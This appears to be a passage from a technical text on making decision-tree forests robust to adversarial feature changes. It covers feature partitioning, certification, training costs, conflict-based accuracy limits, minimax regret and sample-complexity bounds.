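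Each feature belongs to one group, so changing b features can affect at most b of the 2b + 1 trees, and a majority of at least b + 1 trees vote as before. Repeating this with r different random partitions gives r(2b + 1) trees. Each feature is available to at most r of them, so b changes affect at most rb trees and leave a majority of at least r(b + 1) unaffected.

Some trees are wrong before any attack, so a majority of unaffected trees does not guarantee a correct prediction. With b = 1 and 33 partitions, there are 99 trees, and one change can corrupt 33 votes. The majority stays correct with up to 49 wrong votes, so the prediction is safe if at most 16 trees were already wrong. With b = 5 and nine partitions, there are again 99 trees, but one change can corrupt only nine votes, so the prediction is safe even if 40 trees were already wrong. Training for a stronger attacker than expected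 can therefore make the forest more robust.

The price is that each tree sees fewer features. The table shows accuracy on three datasets:

| Dataset | Forest | No change | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Ordinary | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| Spam | Built for b = 1 | 93% | 81% | 34% |
| Spam | Built for b = 5 | 86% | 83% | 77% |
| Breast-cancer | Ordinary | 96% | 91% | 80% |
| Breast-cancer | Built for b = 3 | 95% | 94% | 90% |
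| Wine | Ordinary | 98% | 87% | 15% |
| Wine | Built for b = 5 | 95% | 92% | 79% |

On the spam data, the forest built for five changes loses ten points of ordinary accuracy but gains 59 points when an attacker changes two features. The wine result is less impressive, because always predicting the larger class would be right on 73% of the examples. A simpler method that trains each tree on a random 20% of the features also reached 70% accuracy on spam and 71% on wine against two changes. Much of the benefit therefore comes from limiting how many trees can use any one feature, and strictly partitioning the features adds to it.

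These forests are also quick to certify. For a given input, a program counts, for each feature, the correct trees that test it on the path the input takes. It adds up the largest counts for as many features as the attacker can change, and assumes that those votes all become wrong. For the breast-cancer forest with b = 5 and an attacker with two changes, this certifies an accuracy of 89.2%, while an exhaustive search gives 90.0%. For b = 1 it certifies nothing, although the true accuracy under attack is 67%. On pairs of handwritten digits, the method could certify reasonable accuracy even with more than 20 pixels changed.

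Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) extend the counting argument from trees to ensembles of any kind of model, again giving each member a separate group of features. Each changed feature can move at most one vote, which narrows the gap between the top two classes by at most two. If the leading class has 60 votes and the next has 31, the prediction is therefore safe against 14 changes. Because each member trains only on its own features, the guarantee also covers an attacker who corrupts a few features in the training data.

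### What robustness costs in time

Gerlach and colleagues compared training methods on six datasets, under L-infinity limits chosen so that an ordinary forest would lose about a tenth of its accuracy. They tuned each model for accuracy both with and without an attack. The results for two of the datasets are:

| Method | Ionosphere: accuracy under attack | Training time | Fraud detection: accuracy under attack | Training time |
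|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 83% | 0.15 s | 10% | 0.32 s |
| GROOT forest | 92% | 0.53 s | 76% | 2.5 s |
| Forest with robust splitting | 88% | 0.28 s | 73% | 2.2 s |
| Provably robust boosting | 90% | 36 s | 78% | 47 min |
| TREANT forest | 88% | 48 min | Timeout | Timeout |

GROOT and robust splitting give most of the benefit with a few seconds of training, but their forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. Models from provably robust boosting took about a tenth as long to verify as to train, and TREANT's up to a thousandth, though the quick verification usually didn't make up for the slow training. Verification time also matters during development, because tuning a model for robustness means verifying every candidate. The tuned models also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

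Robust training isn't always necessary. On the wine and census data, an ordinary forest tuned for robustness was within about two percentage points of the best robust method. Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can look robust by mostly predicting the more common class.

### When every model looks equally bad

The results on the diabetes data illustrate this problem. Every robust method in Vos and Verwer's detailed results scored 64.9% at all three attack limits they tested, which is almost exactly the share of the larger class. The provably robust boosted trees in the earlier table had an error of 35.7% on the same data, so they also did no better than always predicting the larger class.

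If the attacker can turn two examples with different classes into the same input, the examples conflict, and no model can classify both correctly under attack. Vos and Verwer find the largest set of conflicting pairs that have no example in common. Any model misclassifies at least one example in each pair, so the size of this set gives an upper limit on any model's accuracy under attack. With an L0 budget of k, examples with different classes conflict whenever they differ in at most 2k features, because the attacker can change up to k features in each. In the toy detector, which has four features, a budget of two lets the attacker make any two inputs identical. If the attacker alters only malicious apps, each one conflicts only with harmless apps that differ from it in at most k features.

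Żychowski, Perrault and Mańdziuk (2023), in *Coevolutionary Algorithm for Building Robust Decision Trees under Minimax Regret*, argue that worst-case accuracy is the wrong target when the attacker can make changes this large. In their example, two of three loan applicants should be accepted, but a large enough change to the data makes all three look identical.

| Data | Best possible accuracy | Always accept | A sensible tree |
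|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Small changes | 3/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Large changes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Both models have a worst-case accuracy of 2/3, so we can't use this measure to choose between them. Regret is how much less accurate a model is on the altered data than the best model for that data. The largest regret is 1/3 for "always accept" and 0 for the sensible tree.

Regret depends on the whole altered dataset and on the best tree for it, so it doesn't fit into the usual scoring of splits. Żychowski and colleagues evolve a population of trees and a population of altered datasets against each other. Their method had the lowest maximum regret on all 20 datasets and the highest worst-case accuracy on 13. The regret result is less surprising because the competing methods don't try to minimize regret.

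Regret is useful for choosing between models that an attacker can defeat equally often. It is a weak measure of whether the chosen model is safe, because a model has zero regret whenever every other model fails at least as badly. An evolutionary search may also miss the alteration with the highest regret, so the value it finds is not a guaranteed upper bound.

### How many flips a learned tree can tolerate

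Learning theorists study how much training data is needed for robustness. In the standard setting, the true class follows an unknown rule on n binary features, and the attacker flips up to k of them. The learned tree fails if its prediction on the altered input differs from the rule's output on that input. The attack can therefore change the true class, unlike in the malware setting, where a malicious app stays malicious.

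The number of examples needed can grow exponentially with k. Suppose k = 20 and there are two possible rules, one giving class 1 only if features 1 to 40 are all 1, and the other only if features 41 to 80 are all 1. If the features are independent coin flips, each rule gives class 1 to about one input in a trillion. A million training examples will almost certainly all have class 0, so the learner can't distinguish the rules. But more than half of all inputs have at least 20 ones among the first 40 features, and 20 flips can turn these into inputs on which the rules disagree. Whatever the learned tree outputs there, it is wrong under one of the rules. So for at least one rule, the attacker succeeds on about a quarter of all inputs or more.

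Each of these rules is a decision tree with 40 tests, so no learner can avoid this for trees in general. If the number of examples is polynomial in n, k can grow only about as fast as log n. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) proves such a lower bound. It also shows that a budget k of order log n is achievable for lists of if-then rules with a fixed maximum number of conditions each, provided that similar inputs have similar probabilities. Trees of fixed depth are a special case, since each leaf gives one such rule.

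Shallow trees can do much better when the features are independent fair coin flips. Suppose the true rule is also a tree, and both trees have at most d tests on any path. Two overlapping leaves, one from each tree, fix at most 2d features between them, so their overlap contains at least 1 in 4^d of all inputs. The trees either agree or disagree on that whole overlap, so a learned tree with error below 1/4^d is correct on every input, and an attacker can't make it fail by changing any number of features. For d = 5, an error below about 0.1% is enough.

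Real features are rarely independent, and this can leave a tree vulnerable to even one flip. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every app that occurs naturally, and the true class depends only on x1. A tree that tests only x2 fits any amount of training data perfectly, but flipping x2 makes it wrong. Gourdeau and colleagues showed in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) that, without assumptions about the data, no learner can guarantee robustness to a single flip, except for trivial classes of rules.
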